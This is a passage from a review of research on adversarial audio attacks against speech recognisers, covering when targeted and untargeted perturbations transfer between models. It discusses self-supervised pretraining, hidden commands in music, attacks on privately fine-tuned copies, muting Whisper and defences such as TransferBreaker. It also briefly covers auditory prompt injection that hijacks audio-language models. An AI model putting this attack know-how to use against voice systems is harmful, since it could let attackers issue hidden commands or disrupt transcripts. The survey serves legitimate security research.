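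Targeted attacks made on the CTC version still mostly failed on the encoder-decoder version. The WER against the attacker's sentence was 85.8%, where 0% would be complete success. An untargeted attack on the same pair raised the WER against the correct transcript from 5% to 121%. The perturbations clearly disturbed the shared encoder, but the other decoder didn't turn that disturbance into the attacker's sentence. However, the targeted attack also had trouble on the CTC version itself, where it produced the exact sentence in 91% of cases, with an average SNR of 23 dB.

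### Full-size recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues believe the transfer rate on DeepSpeech stayed at 0% because the model's size and the complexity of its training data are enough to prevent transfer, whatever else changes. To check this, they trained several copies of wav2letter, a full-size recogniser that uses convolution instead of a recurrent network, on the roughly 1,000 hours of speech in LibriSpeech. None of their adversarial examples transferred between the copies.

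Removing the recurrent network doubled transfer in the digit recogniser, but recurrence cannot be the only cause of poor transfer, because the wav2letter result shows that targeted attacks can fail to transfer without it. It is less clear that network size reduces transfer. No condition in the study enlarged the network while keeping the vocabulary and sentence length fixed, and targeted attacks do transfer between image classifiers such as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the digit recogniser.

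The effects may also combine in ways that the study couldn't reveal, since it changed only one component at a time. Removing the recurrent network raised the rate per word from 42% to 88%, and the larger vocabulary cut it by slightly more than half. If these effects multiply, a 30-word recogniser without recurrence would have a rate of about 40% per word and 6% for a three-word command. Wav2letter's rate could be near zero on sentences that short only if its much larger vocabulary or its size lowered transfer much further. On 15-word sentences, a rate of 40% per word would produce about one success in a million. The paper gives neither the number of wav2letter examples nor the length of the chosen sentences, so readers can't tell which case applies.

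Attacks that target a chosen sentence still don't often transfer between full-size models trained from scratch, even though many current recognisers have neither a recurrent network nor an MFCC step. This suggests that those two components were not the main obstacles. When Olivier and Raj tried attacks made on a Transformer encoder on the LSTM encoder-decoder, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 96%. From the LSTM encoder to a Transformer encoder-decoder, it was 108%. Each of those pairs includes a recurrent model, but Olivier and colleagues also trained two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 without its usual pretraining. Both models took raw audio and used Transformers, and the targeted score for whole words was zero in both directions.

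*DistriBlock* (2023) also reports that targeted attacks failed to transfer within a mixed set of LSTM, wav2vec and Transformer recognisers, with a WER much closer to 100% than to 0% in every case. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studied attacks that make Whisper leave out some or all of a transcript. Neither kind transferred between the tiny and small English versions of Whisper, even though an empty transcript is a far simpler goal than a chosen sentence. A simple goal therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, even between models from the same family.

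Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to remain resistant because the components that hinder transfer also make recognisers more accurate. Their own figures support this only in part. Replacing the MFCC step or the recurrent network left accuracy within one point of the control, and developers have since dropped both from many systems. A general-purpose recogniser does need a large vocabulary and output of variable length, and these are the factors most likely to keep chosen sentences from transferring. (Speaker recognition usually needs neither, which Abdullah and colleagues give as the reason that attacks on it transfer.)

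But a long output makes transfer difficult only if the two models respond differently to the same perturbation. Olivier and colleagues argue that a more demanding goal forces the attack to use more of the features the surrogate model has learned, which the target model must share for the attack to work. Recognisers trained from scratch may share too few of them. Speech is redundant enough that people can follow it with most of its frequencies filtered out, so two models can rely on different parts of the signal and transcribe equally well. If some other kind of training led separate models to learn mostly the same features, even attacks that target a long, specific sentence could transfer.

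## Chosen-text attacks between models with self-supervised pretraining

Chosen-text attacks appear to transfer better between speech recognisers that have had self-supervised pretraining. In two studies from 2022, Raphael Olivier and his co-authors altered audio so that one recogniser would output a chosen sentence. Other recognisers often transcribed much of the same sentence if they too had been pretrained this way. These results are the main exception to the failures on DeepSpeech, where no chosen command transferred. It is hard to say how much of the effect comes from pretraining itself, because the models also shared training data and a network design.

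### Three versions of wav2vec 2.0

Olivier and Raj came across the effect while comparing how well different designs withstand attacks. Four of their seven recognisers had no self-supervised pretraining. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, two of the standard "base" size and one larger. The two base models started from the same pretrained network, but their developers fine-tuned one on 960 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 100.

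The targeted attack used 100 recordings from LibriSpeech. For each one, Olivier and Raj chose whichever of three fixed sentences was closest in length to what the speaker said. With white-box access, the attack made all three versions of wav2vec 2.0 output the exact sentence every time, at an average SNR of 32 to 35 dB. The altered recordings then had these effects on the other versions:

| Surrogate model | Target model | WER against the attacker's sentence | Targeted score |
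|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 hours | Base, 100 hours | 48% | 52% |
| Base, 100 hours | Base, 960 hours | 61% | 39% |
| Large | Base, 960 hours | 63% | 37% |
| Base, 960 hours | Large | 91% | 9% |

In the pairs without self-supervised pretraining, the WER against the attacker's sentence was never below 85.8%, and that pair shared an encoder.

The two base models share a pretrained network, so some transfer between them is unsurprising. The large model has a different size and started from different weights, yet more than a third of the attacker's text still carried over from it to a base model. Olivier and Raj concluded that shared starting weights can't explain all the transfer, and suggested that self-supervised pretraining may be a condition for it.

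The attack mostly failed in the opposite direction, from base to large. Loudness may explain part of the difference, since the perturbations made on the large model had about twice the power, with an average SNR of 32 dB compared with 35 dB for the base model. The large model may also rely on more patterns in the sound than the base model does. An attack on the large model would then have to control most of the patterns that matter to the base model, while an attack on the base model would leave some of the large model's patterns untouched.

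### Eighty-five recordings and twelve target models

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier and colleagues followed up this result with an attack designed to transfer, using two surrogate models at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. HuBERT has nearly the same network as wav2vec 2.0 but was pretrained on a different task, predicting which group of similar sounds a hidden sound belongs to. A perturbation that works on both models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of either task.

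The researchers used a third model to stop the attack before the perturbation overfitted the surrogates. They checked how well the perturbation worked on this model as the attack went on, but didn't use its gradients.

They also left dropout on in the surrogate models. Dropout disables a random part of a network at each training step to keep the network from depending on a few units, and developers normally turn it off after training. With dropout on, each step of the attack uses a slightly different network, so the perturbation has to work on most of them. This serves much the same purpose as randomly resizing an image during an attack. Without dropout, the perturbations worked less well on models that weren't used to optimise them.

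The result was 85 adversarial examples at an SNR of about 30 dB, which Olivier and colleagues tried on 12 other recognisers. The targeted scores, counted by word, fell into three groups:

| Target models | Number of models | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on data similar to the surrogates' | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised pretraining on other data | 2 | About 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–7.5% |

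Since every target model received the same 85 files, neither the choice of recordings nor the loudness of the perturbation can explain the differences between the groups. Dropout and the stopping rule can't explain them either, though both probably raised the scores. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom groups. Even if each sentence transferred completely or not at all, a score based on 85 recordings would have a margin of error of only about 5 to 11 percentage points. The scores in the bottom group may come almost entirely from common words, such as "the", that happened to appear in both the chosen sentence and the recogniser's output.

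*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2023), a later version of the work, describes the result as transfer "with up to 80% accuracy". That doesn't mean that 80% of the attacks produced the chosen sentence. A score of 81% could come from target models that transcribed about four in five chosen sentences perfectly and failed on the rest, or from a model that got about two words wrong in every ten-word sentence and never got a whole sentence right. If the words of a ten-word sentence transferred independently, 12% of sentences would be entirely correct at a score of 81%, and 0.1% at a score of 50%. Words probably succeed or fail together to some extent, so the true figures are likely to be higher.

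The distinction matters less to some attackers than to others. An attacker who wants a filter to flag a recording may need only a few offensive words in the transcript, whereas a voice assistant may ignore a command with one wrong word.

### The same network with and without pretraining

The 12 target models differed in many ways besides pretraining, and both surrogates were self-supervised, so the models without pretraining may have been too unlike the surrogates. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks of two sizes on transcribed speech alone and compared them with pretrained networks of the same design. They used the models as surrogates for one another and measured success by character instead of by word because the scores were low.

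Attacks between pretrained models scored 25% to 46%, while attacks between the two models trained from scratch scored 19% to 23%. (The paper's caption and column headings disagree about which models were the surrogates, but this doesn't affect the two ranges, because each covers attacks in both directions.)

Unrelated English sentences score about 15% to 20% by character, so the models trained from scratch did little or no better than chance. If 20% counts as no success, a score of 46% is about a third of the way to complete success, and 25% is about 6% of the way. Pretraining therefore made a clear difference in the best cases and a small one in the worst.

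The effect is much weaker than in the main experiment, where scores reached 81% even though Olivier and colleagues counted whole words, which is usually stricter. The attack in that experiment used two surrogates and a third model to guide it. Pretraining seems to make transfer possible, but the attacker still needs a method that exploits it.

The network design alone doesn't make attacks transfer, since the same design without pretraining gave almost no transfer. But the comparison doesn't show that pretraining would have the same effect in another design. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and several of their successors have nearly the same design, and attacks might transfer much less between pretrained recognisers whose designs differed more.

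Accuracy is another possible confounder. The networks that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch recognised speech less accurately than the pretrained ones, because this design needs pretraining to perform well. Two poorly trained models may differ from each other more than two good ones, and that alone could reduce transfer.

Accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One accurate Transformer without self-supervised pretraining scored only 6.49% in the main experiment. The recognisers without pretraining that Olivier and Raj tested had word error rates of about 4% to 6%, and chosen-text attacks barely transferred between them either. But neither comparison holds everything else constant. The cleanest test would use two accurate recognisers of the same design, trained from scratch on the same data. The wav2letter experiment by Abdullah and colleagues comes closest, and no attack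 transferred there.

Training data may also matter. The surrogates were trained largely on audiobook recordings, and the six most vulnerable target models were trained on similar material. The two models pretrained on other data scored only about 20%. If pretraining alone were enough to make a model vulnerable, these two should have been about as vulnerable as the other six. But with only two such models, some other difference could be responsible for their lower scores.

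Shared training data alone isn't enough to make chosen sentences transfer either. The recognisers in Olivier and Raj's comparison had all trained on LibriSpeech, with or without pretraining, but only the wav2vec 2.0 models showed substantial transfer. Transfer also doesn't require an enormous amount of audio, at least between models with the same starting weights, because the base models used only LibriSpeech's 960 hours for pretraining. The combination of pretraining and similar data fits the results better than either factor alone.

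Olivier and colleagues called self-supervised learning the main cause of transfer in the 2022 version of their paper, but "a major cause" in the 2023 version. The weaker wording fits the evidence better.

### The feature-overlap explanation

Olivier and colleagues attribute the effect to feature overlap, meaning that pretrained models rely on more of the same fragile patterns in sound. A perturbation that disturbs many patterns may cause an error even if the target model relies on only some of them. Making the target model output a chosen sentence requires more overlap, because the attack has to suppress the evidence for each spoken word and supply evidence for another. The target model may also respond to patterns that the surrogate didn't use, which still point to the original words.

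A moderate increase in the overlap between the patterns two models use could make chosen-text transfer common instead of rare, while hardly changing how often untargeted attacks transfer. As a rough illustration, suppose an attack relies on 20 patterns and produces the chosen text only if the target model uses all of them. If the target uses each pattern with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. This rises to 12% at a probability of 0.9 and 82% at 0.99. An untargeted attack that needs only 5 of the 20 patterns would succeed almost every time at all three probabilities.

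Self-supervised pretraining could increase the overlap because almost any regularity in the audio can help a model predict hidden sounds. A model that learns only to transcribe can ignore any pattern it doesn't need for choosing the right letters. Models that learn to predict hidden sounds well may therefore learn most of the same patterns, which they keep during fine-tuning.

The paper's tests mainly support the claim that more demanding goals make transfer harder. Neither the image-ranking test nor the attack that only added the word "But" involved a self-supervised model, so neither shows that pretraining increases overlap. The comparison of models with and without pretraining is consistent with greater overlap, but it measures transfer, not the features themselves. The 2023 abstract reports that comparison but not the explanation.

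More direct evidence would come from comparing the internal responses or gradients of pairs of models and checking whether attacks transfer better between more similar pairs. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) does part of this. It studies the networks that convert audio into internal representations for speech recognisers and for language models that accept audio. The attack pushes these representations away from those of the original speech, using HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, a network that converts speech into discrete tokens, and the plain MFCC calculation together as surrogates.

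The gradients of the different networks partly pointed in the same directions. Zhang and colleagues extracted the direction that the gradients had most in common and altered 30 recordings along that direction alone. This raised the WER on HuBERT to 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack. Without that direction, the attack produced a WER of only 26%, so most of the damage to HuBERT came from the direction the networks shared.

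This supports the idea that different speech models share weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining. HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so the shared direction partly reflects HuBERT's own gradient. Whisper's encoder, another surrogate, is not self-supervised, so shared directions may not be specific to self-supervised models. The attack also aimed only to cause errors, rather than to produce a chosen transcription. Zhang and colleagues add that the contribution of each component depends on the target model.

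### Newer models and a counterexample

Studies since 2022 have tested parts of the claim on other models, but none seems to have directly repeated the pretraining comparison on newer recognisers. Whisper would be a natural test because it is accurate, widely used and has no self-supervised stage. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, showed that an attacker with white-box access can make Whisper output a chosen sentence. The attack succeeded on 53% to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. The first token was particularly hard to change, so they weighted it twice as heavily as the others in the loss. They didn't measure whether the attacks transferred between models.

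An attack made on a CTC model might fail on Whisper partly because of the difficulty with the first token, on which all the later ones depend. Even attacks that only cause errors seem to follow the same division between model families. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, these attacks transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in both directions, but not from wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper.

Attacks that aim for a chosen outcome can also transfer between models that share a public audio encoder, even when their language models differ. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested attacks meant to trigger a behaviour of the attacker's choosing in language models that take audio as input. The attacks succeeded 37% to 65% of the time on a commercial voice model that used the same audio encoder as the surrogate but a different language model.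 However, triggering a behaviour is easier than producing an exact transcript, and models that share an encoder's weights are much more closely related than models that have only had similar pretraining.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that self-supervised pretraining isn't necessary for chosen-text attacks to transfer. Its ZQ-Attack used four small surrogate models without such pretraining, two convolutional networks and two Conformers. It hid ten short commands, such as "open the door" and "turn on airplane mode", in songs. All 16 open recognisers, including four sizes of Whisper, transcribed all ten commands exactly.

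The attack differs from the one by Olivier and colleagues in several ways that favour transfer. It starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command, at the lowest volume at which all four surrogates still recognise it, and optimises the sound from there. The SNR averaged 19.7 dB and ranged from 13 to 25 dB depending on the target model. At the average, the perturbation was about three times as large in amplitude, relative to the carrier, as one at 30 dB. The carrier was music, so the attack didn't have to replace a clearly spoken sentence. A command also counted as a success if any of its adversarial examples worked on the target model, though an attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know which one to use.

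A listening test with 38 people suggests that some of the original voice remained after the optimisation. Participants reported background speech in 46% of the altered clips when listening through headphones, and they had recognised 23% of the commands after hearing the clips twice. The perturbations may have transferred partly because they still contained the sounds of the command, which any good recogniser has to detect. The researchers also noticed that more accurate recognisers tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that these models are better at picking up faint signals.

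With one surrogate model instead of four, ZQ-Attack still succeeded for 81% of the commands on average, but at an SNR more than 5 dB lower. Chosen commands can therefore transfer without self-supervised pretraining when the perturbation is louder and the carrier is music. No comparable result exists for recognisers trained from scratch when the perturbation must replace one spoken sentence with another at an SNR as high as 30 dB.

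## Error-causing attacks across model families and fine-tuned copies

An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, so it can succeed without controlling what the output says. This is why the audio that Olivier and colleagues tested in 2022 scored far higher as an untargeted attack than as a targeted one. Most of the newer evidence on untargeted attacks dates from 2026. Errors transfer most reliably when the target model is a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate. Between separately trained models, the results vary widely and seem to depend on how the attacker changes the sound.

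### Private copies of public models

Many organisations take a public recogniser such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the new weights secret. An attacker can't compute gradients on the private copy but can download the public model and attack that instead. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues measured how much this secrecy protects the private copy.

Researchers started with four multilingual models: two versions of Whisper, a large wav2vec 2.0 model and MMS-1B, a CTC model that covers more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of Common Voice speech each time, to make 12 private copies. For every test recording, they ran 50 steps of an untargeted attack on the public model and then gave the perturbed audio to the private copy. The SNR was at least 27 dB, so the speech had at least 500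 times the power of the perturbation.

The mean WER of the copies rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The table gives averages over the three languages, and its last two columns show copies with a defence.

| Public model | WER of the public model under attack | Ordinary copy, no attack | Ordinary copy under attack | Copy with standard adversarial fine-tuning, under attack | Copy with TransferBreaker, under attack |
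|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 143% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 27% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 148% | 16% | 83% | 43% | 26% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 115% | 18% | 100% | 41% | 31% |
| MMS-1B | 137% | 16% | 93% | 38% | 26% |

Loudness can't explain the errors. When the researchers added a babble of voices to the Polish recordings at an SNR of 15 dB, about 16 times the relative power of the perturbations, the WER of three ordinary copies rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points. The transferred perturbations raised it by 74 to 77 points.

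Fine-tuning on more data gave little protection against these attacks. Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish speech. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, accuracy on unaltered audio kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points and stayed at about 82%. Fine-tuning apparently improves the copy's accuracy on the new data but leaves most of the public model's weaknesses in place. A similar shared origin is also the suspected reason CommanderSong worked on iFlytek's recogniser.

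Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box attack on the copy. But they report white-box attacks only for copies with a defence, so readers can't check this comparison for ordinary copies. They also tested attacks from each public model only on that model's own copies. An attack from an unrelated public model would have shown how much of the damage depends on shared weights.

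### What the wrong transcripts look like

The mean character error rate rose from 4.3% to 48.3%, so a WER of 92.6% doesn't mean that almost nothing of the speech survives. Sentence length doesn't inflate the word or character error rate, though it would inflate a count of sentences with at least one error.

The kind of error depends on how the model produces text. A CTC model labels each frame, so its mistakes stay close to the sounds that caused them, but it often splits words. In one Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". All three words are wrong and two are added, which gives a WER of 167%, although only a third of the characters need correcting.

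Whisper's mistakes are less local because its decoder conditions each token on the previous ones. Under attack, it may repeat itself endlessly or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. It transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell that this output is wrong, although the damage to the Polish output is easy to see.

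### Training a copy to resist the public model's attacks

The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning. At each training step, developers compute a perturbation that fools the current version of the copy, then train the copy to transcribe the altered audio correctly. In the first-order formula, this shrinks the copy's gradient, which makes the copy less sensitive to perturbations in every direction. This is hard to achieve in a model that has to choose from tens of thousands of tokens many times per sentence.

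An attacker who has only the public model will use only that model's gradient, so the copy mainly needs to become less sensitive in that one direction. TransferBreaker, the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose, therefore computes many of its training perturbations on the unchanged public model. It minimises

L(x) + 4 L(x + δ) + 2.5 ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖² / d

where L is the copy's transcription loss, h_t(x + δ) is the output of its encoder for the altered audio, h_b(x) is the output of the public model's encoder for the original audio, and d is the number of values in each output. The last term keeps the perturbation from moving the copy's internal representation far from where the public model would put the clean speech. About half of the perturbations come from the public model alone. The others come from a mixture of both models' gradients, which starts with the public model's and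 ends with equal weight on each.

Under attack from the public model, the mean WER was 42.8% with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 27.8% with TransferBreaker. Both defences also raised the WER on unaltered audio, from 16.4% to 20.3% with standard fine-tuning and 18.9% with TransferBreaker. Cleaning the audio before transcription worked less well. When a speech denoiser processed the audio before Whisper medium, the WER under attack was still 64% in Polish and 63% in Portuguese. Rebuilding the audio with a diffusion model lowered the WER only to 52% and 54%, and led to many more errors on ordinary speech.

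TransferBreaker gives much less protection against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can fine-tune the same public model with the same defence on other data and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues simulated this with audiobook recordings in Polish and Portuguese. Across six combinations of model and language, the WER was 43.1%, compared with about 24% when the attack came from the public model. Standard adversarial fine-tuning had a WER of 45.0% against the informed attacker, so TransferBreaker's large advantage shrank to about two points. The researchers didn't repeat their training runs, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

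The mixed perturbations still matter against the informed attacker. Copies trained only on the public model's perturbations, without the other two components, had a WER of about 57% against that attacker. These copies resisted the public model's own attacks about as well as copies trained with the full method, and slightly better on Whisper medium. A defence can therefore work well against the attack it was designed for but poorly against a small variation of it.

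### Surrogates that differ only by seed

Nafez and colleagues also gave the attacker a surrogate with the same starting weights, defence, data and settings as the private copy. Only the random seed for fine-tuning differed. The figures below are averages over Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, all defended with TransferBreaker.

| What the attacker uses to compute the perturbation | WER of the private copy |
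|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
| The public model | 26% |
| A defended surrogate trained on other data | 45% |
| A defended surrogate that differs only by seed | 49% |
| The private copy itself | 58% |

Attacks built on the surrogate that differed only by seed caused almost 80% as many extra errors as a white-box attack. In the DeepSpeech experiments of 2020, no command transferred between models that differed only by seed. The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. The DeepSpeech models were trained from scratch, while most of what these copies learned came from the same public model. The defence applied to these copies may also have removed the weaknesses specific to each one and left the shared ones. A seed-only test on undefended copies would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

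### An apparent conflict over CTC models and Whisper

An attacker can't always guess which model an organisation has built on, so it matters whether errors also transfer between separately trained model families. Two studies from June 2026 appear to disagree. *Hearing the Unspoken* found that attacks on CTC models had almost no effect on Whisper, and concluded that the difference in architecture is a barrier. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Whisper to make attack audio that caused many errors in CTC models.

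*Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack that disrupts speech recognition while someone is still talking. A program listens for one to four seconds, and a language model predicts the words likely to follow. A small generator network then produces three seconds of perturbation to play over the coming speech. The researchers trained the generator on one recogniser and tested it on others. At its strongest, a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised that model's word error rate (WER) from 2% to 35.6% and HuBERT's from 2% to 19.1%. Over 12 combinations of listening time and delay, the average WER was 11.3% for attacks transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT and 8.4% in the other direction.

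These averages understate the damage within the three altered seconds because they also include all the words outside them. In the strongest case, HuBERT's median WER within those seconds was 56%. White noise of the same loudness changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate by at most 0.2 points.

The same kind of audio had almost no effect on Whisper-small. The four attacks tested were a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0, another trained on HuBERT, a generator that received the actual upcoming words instead of a prediction, and a single fixed perturbation for all recordings. Whisper's WER was about 4% without an attack and never exceeded 5.3% with one. Even within the altered seconds, the median WER was zero.

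Liao and colleagues perturb a recording's features rather than its sound wave. They use WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, to turn the recording into a sequence of features, and a vocoder, a network that turns such features back into sound. Over 50 steps, the attack makes small changes to the features so that Whisper-small's transcript of the resulting audio is as wrong as possible. This audio raised the WER to 75.4% on Whisper-small, 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on a CTC version of HuBERT and 42.1% on a CTC version of wav2vec 2.0.

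| | *Hearing the Unspoken* | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small |
| Target model from the other family | Whisper-small | HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 |
| Change to the audio | Perturbation added to the wave | Altered features turned back into sound |
| Part of the recording | Three seconds | All of it |
| Perturbation size | SNR of 20 dB in those seconds | No SNR given |
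| Optimised for each recording | No | Yes |
| Highest WER on the surrogate | 35.6% | 75.4% |
| Highest WER on the other family | 5.3% | 42.1% |

### What could explain the difference

The two studies tested opposite directions, so their results could differ partly because attacks transfer from Whisper to CTC models but not the other way. Direction can't fully explain the difference, because Liao and colleagues also made ordinary waveform perturbations on Whisper-small, and most of these transferred poorly to the same CTC models.

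Perturbation size doesn't explain much either. At 20 dB, the perturbations that failed on Whisper had at least five times the relative power of those that transferred to fine-tuned copies. Liao and colleagues limited several of their ordinary perturbations to 2% of the maximum amplitude. If speech is typically at 5 to 10% of the maximum and most samples reached the limit, the SNR was about 8 to 14 dB. Those perturbations were probably louder than the ones in *Hearing the Unspoken*, but most still had little effect across families.

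The size of the feature attack is hard to compare with either. A vocoder rebuilds the whole wave, so the new recording can sound like the old one while differing from it at nearly every sample, and all of that difference would count as noise in an SNR. Liao and colleagues instead used ten volunteers, who heard no difference in 86% of the pairs they compared and transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%. These results suggest that the attack is fairly subtle, although the volunteers were few.

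The type of change is therefore the best-supported explanation. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, the feature attack and the iterative waveform attacks used the same surrogate, recordings and number of steps. Liao and colleagues suggest that the features represent speech sounds that every recogniser needs, whereas changes to individual samples exploit details of one model.

Another possible reason would make the result less general. WavLM is a close relative of HuBERT and had similar pretraining, so an attack that searches through WavLM's features is searching patterns that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 probably use too. In effect, the attacker has two surrogates, one of them from the target's own family. If this is the reason, the attack should work less well on CTC models without self-supervised pretraining, which Liao and colleagues did not test.

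The vocoder itself might also cause some errors. Whisper-small had a WER of 6.6% on audio that went through the same process without the attack, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings. There is no such figure for the CTC models. The vocoder would have to raise their WER far more than it raises Whisper's to account for a WER of about 40%, which is unlikely but easy to check.

Weakness alone doesn't explain why the attacks in *Hearing the Unspoken* almost completely failed on Whisper. An attack generator that has to work instantly is weak, and none of the four attacks tried on Whisper was optimised for the individual recording. But that weakness would have reduced transfer to HuBERT as well. In the strongest setting, about half of the extra errors on wav2vec 2.0 carried over to HuBERT and less than 3% to Whisper.

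The paper attributes this to Whisper's log-mel features and to its decoder, which can use the surrounding words to guess a damaged one. Whisper's encoder also relates every moment in a 30-second segment to every other, so it could use the clean speech on both sides of the three altered seconds. A perturbation over the whole recording would remove that clean speech. The evidence therefore shows that short, quickly generated perturbations don't transfer from CTC models to Whisper, but it doesn't establish that the two architectures prevent transfer in general. A better test would optimise both kinds of change for each full recording and try them in both directions.

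### Silencing one version of Whisper

An attack can also make a recogniser output nothing. Whisper ends every transcript with a special end-of-text token, and Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that would make the model produce this token first. For each of eight versions of Whisper, they optimised one 0.64-second segment, with an amplitude of at most 2% of the maximum, to go in front of any recording. The segments made the models output nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen recordings, and also worked on over 90% of recordings from three other collections of speech.

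Raina and colleagues took adversarial segments made for the tiny and medium multilingual Whisper models and tried each on three other sizes. The success rate was 0.0% in all six cases, and the transcripts were as long as usual. Each segment thus depends on one model, even though the whole family uses the same token. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) later found that attacks that remove text also failed to transfer between two sizes of Whisper.

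Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-text token having no natural sound. The word "boy" sounds the same whichever model processes it, so different models have to represent it in similar ways. Without a sound to constrain it, the end-of-text token can sit in a different place in each model. To test this, they compared the token's position relative to ordinary words in pairs of models. They expected that one sound could mute both models if the difference in position was no more than two standard deviations above the average difference for ordinary words.

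Their own figures only partly fit this. The tiny and medium multilingual models differ by 4.2 on this measure, well under the limit of about 10.2, yet segments made for one had no effect on the other. Five of the six failed transfers were between pairs that meet the criterion. A shared sound might still exist for those pairs, but the optimisation could miss it because an attack on one model doesn't favour sounds that also work on another.

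If so, optimising a segment on several models at once should help, but it helped only a little. A segment optimised on the English-only tiny, base and small models silenced tiny and base on at least 98% of recordings but never silenced small. When the medium model was added, the best segment worked on tiny and medium but not on base or small. Each segment was tested here on the models it was optimised on, so even the successes are not examples of transfer.

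Adversarial training also seems to stop some attacks from transferring between copies of a model. Liao and colleagues optimised a muting segment on Whisper-small, where it produced a WER of 99.5%. On four adversarially trained copies of that model, the WER was about 6%, almost the same as without an attack. Their feature attack still produced a WER of 67% to 71% on those copies. An attack that must trigger one special token may depend more on the exact weights than one that can succeed with any wrong words.

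### Models that answer questions about audio

Some newer models take in audio, and sometimes video, and answer questions in text. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, January 2026) tested three that combine audio, video and language (VideoLLaMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni). The researchers added the same perturbation to the audio of many clips and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Perturbations made for one model changed only 1.1% to 4.6% of correct answers when tried on another.

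This is weak evidence that such attacks don't transfer, because the same perturbations changed only 4.4% to 10.3% of answers on the models they were made for. The perturbation made on Qwen 3 Omni changed 4.4% of that model's answers and 3.8% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's, so most of its small effect transferred. The models could also see the video, which may often contain the answer. The perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 had about 14 times the power of the original sound, so quietness doesn't explain the small effects.

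Hussain and colleagues had far more success attacking VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder, changing 89% of the model's correct answers. They also measured how far this kind of perturbation moved the outputs of several encoders, using a similarity score where 1 means no change in direction. The score was 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2's own encoder, 0.62 for an independent audio classifier and at least 0.70 for the two Qwen models' encoders. So the perturbation had some effect on encoders it wasn't made for, but the similarity score doesn't measure how many answers would change.

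For models that mainly handle speech, the strongest results still come from attacks with white-box access. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the muting attack to Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, two language models with speech encoders, optimising audio segments separately for each. A 0.64-second segment silenced almost nothing, but a 3.2-second segment silenced Qwen2-Audio on every test recording and Granite-Speech on 98.5%. With beam search, the rate for Granite-Speech fell to 46%, so changing only the decoding method can weaken the attack.

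The best evidence of transfer between speech-language models is still the 2026 attack on a commercial voice model that shared the surrogate's audio encoder. Qwen2-Audio would allow a similar test because, according to Ma and colleagues, its encoder comes from Whisper large-v3. An attacker could use only the public Whisper model to craft audio that disrupts the encoder, then test whether that audio causes errors in Qwen2-Audio's answers.

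## Transfer between speaker recognition systems

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues described poor transfer as a property of both speech and speaker recognition, but they tested transfer only on speech recognition. By 2022 they had changed their view, writing that text-independent speaker recognition, where people can say anything they like, doesn't have the same protection. Measurements by other groups mostly support the later view. Perturbations made on one speaker recognition system have often fooled another, including commercial services. But success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the two systems, the attacker's goal and how close a match the target system requires.

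### One decision instead of a sentence

An attack on speaker recognition has to change only one decision. This can matter a lot, as transfer reached 99% for the small digit recogniser of 2022 once it output a single label. The speaker embedding also covers the whole recording, often by averaging features over all the frames, so a perturbation can fail in some frames and still succeed overall. All speaker embeddings are meant to tell voices apart, so two networks may arrange voices similarly even if they have nothing else in common.

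An attacker may want to avoid recognition, pass as any enrolled speaker, or impersonate one chosen person. Researchers call both of the first two goals "untargeted", although of the two, only passing as an enrolled speaker gives the attacker access.

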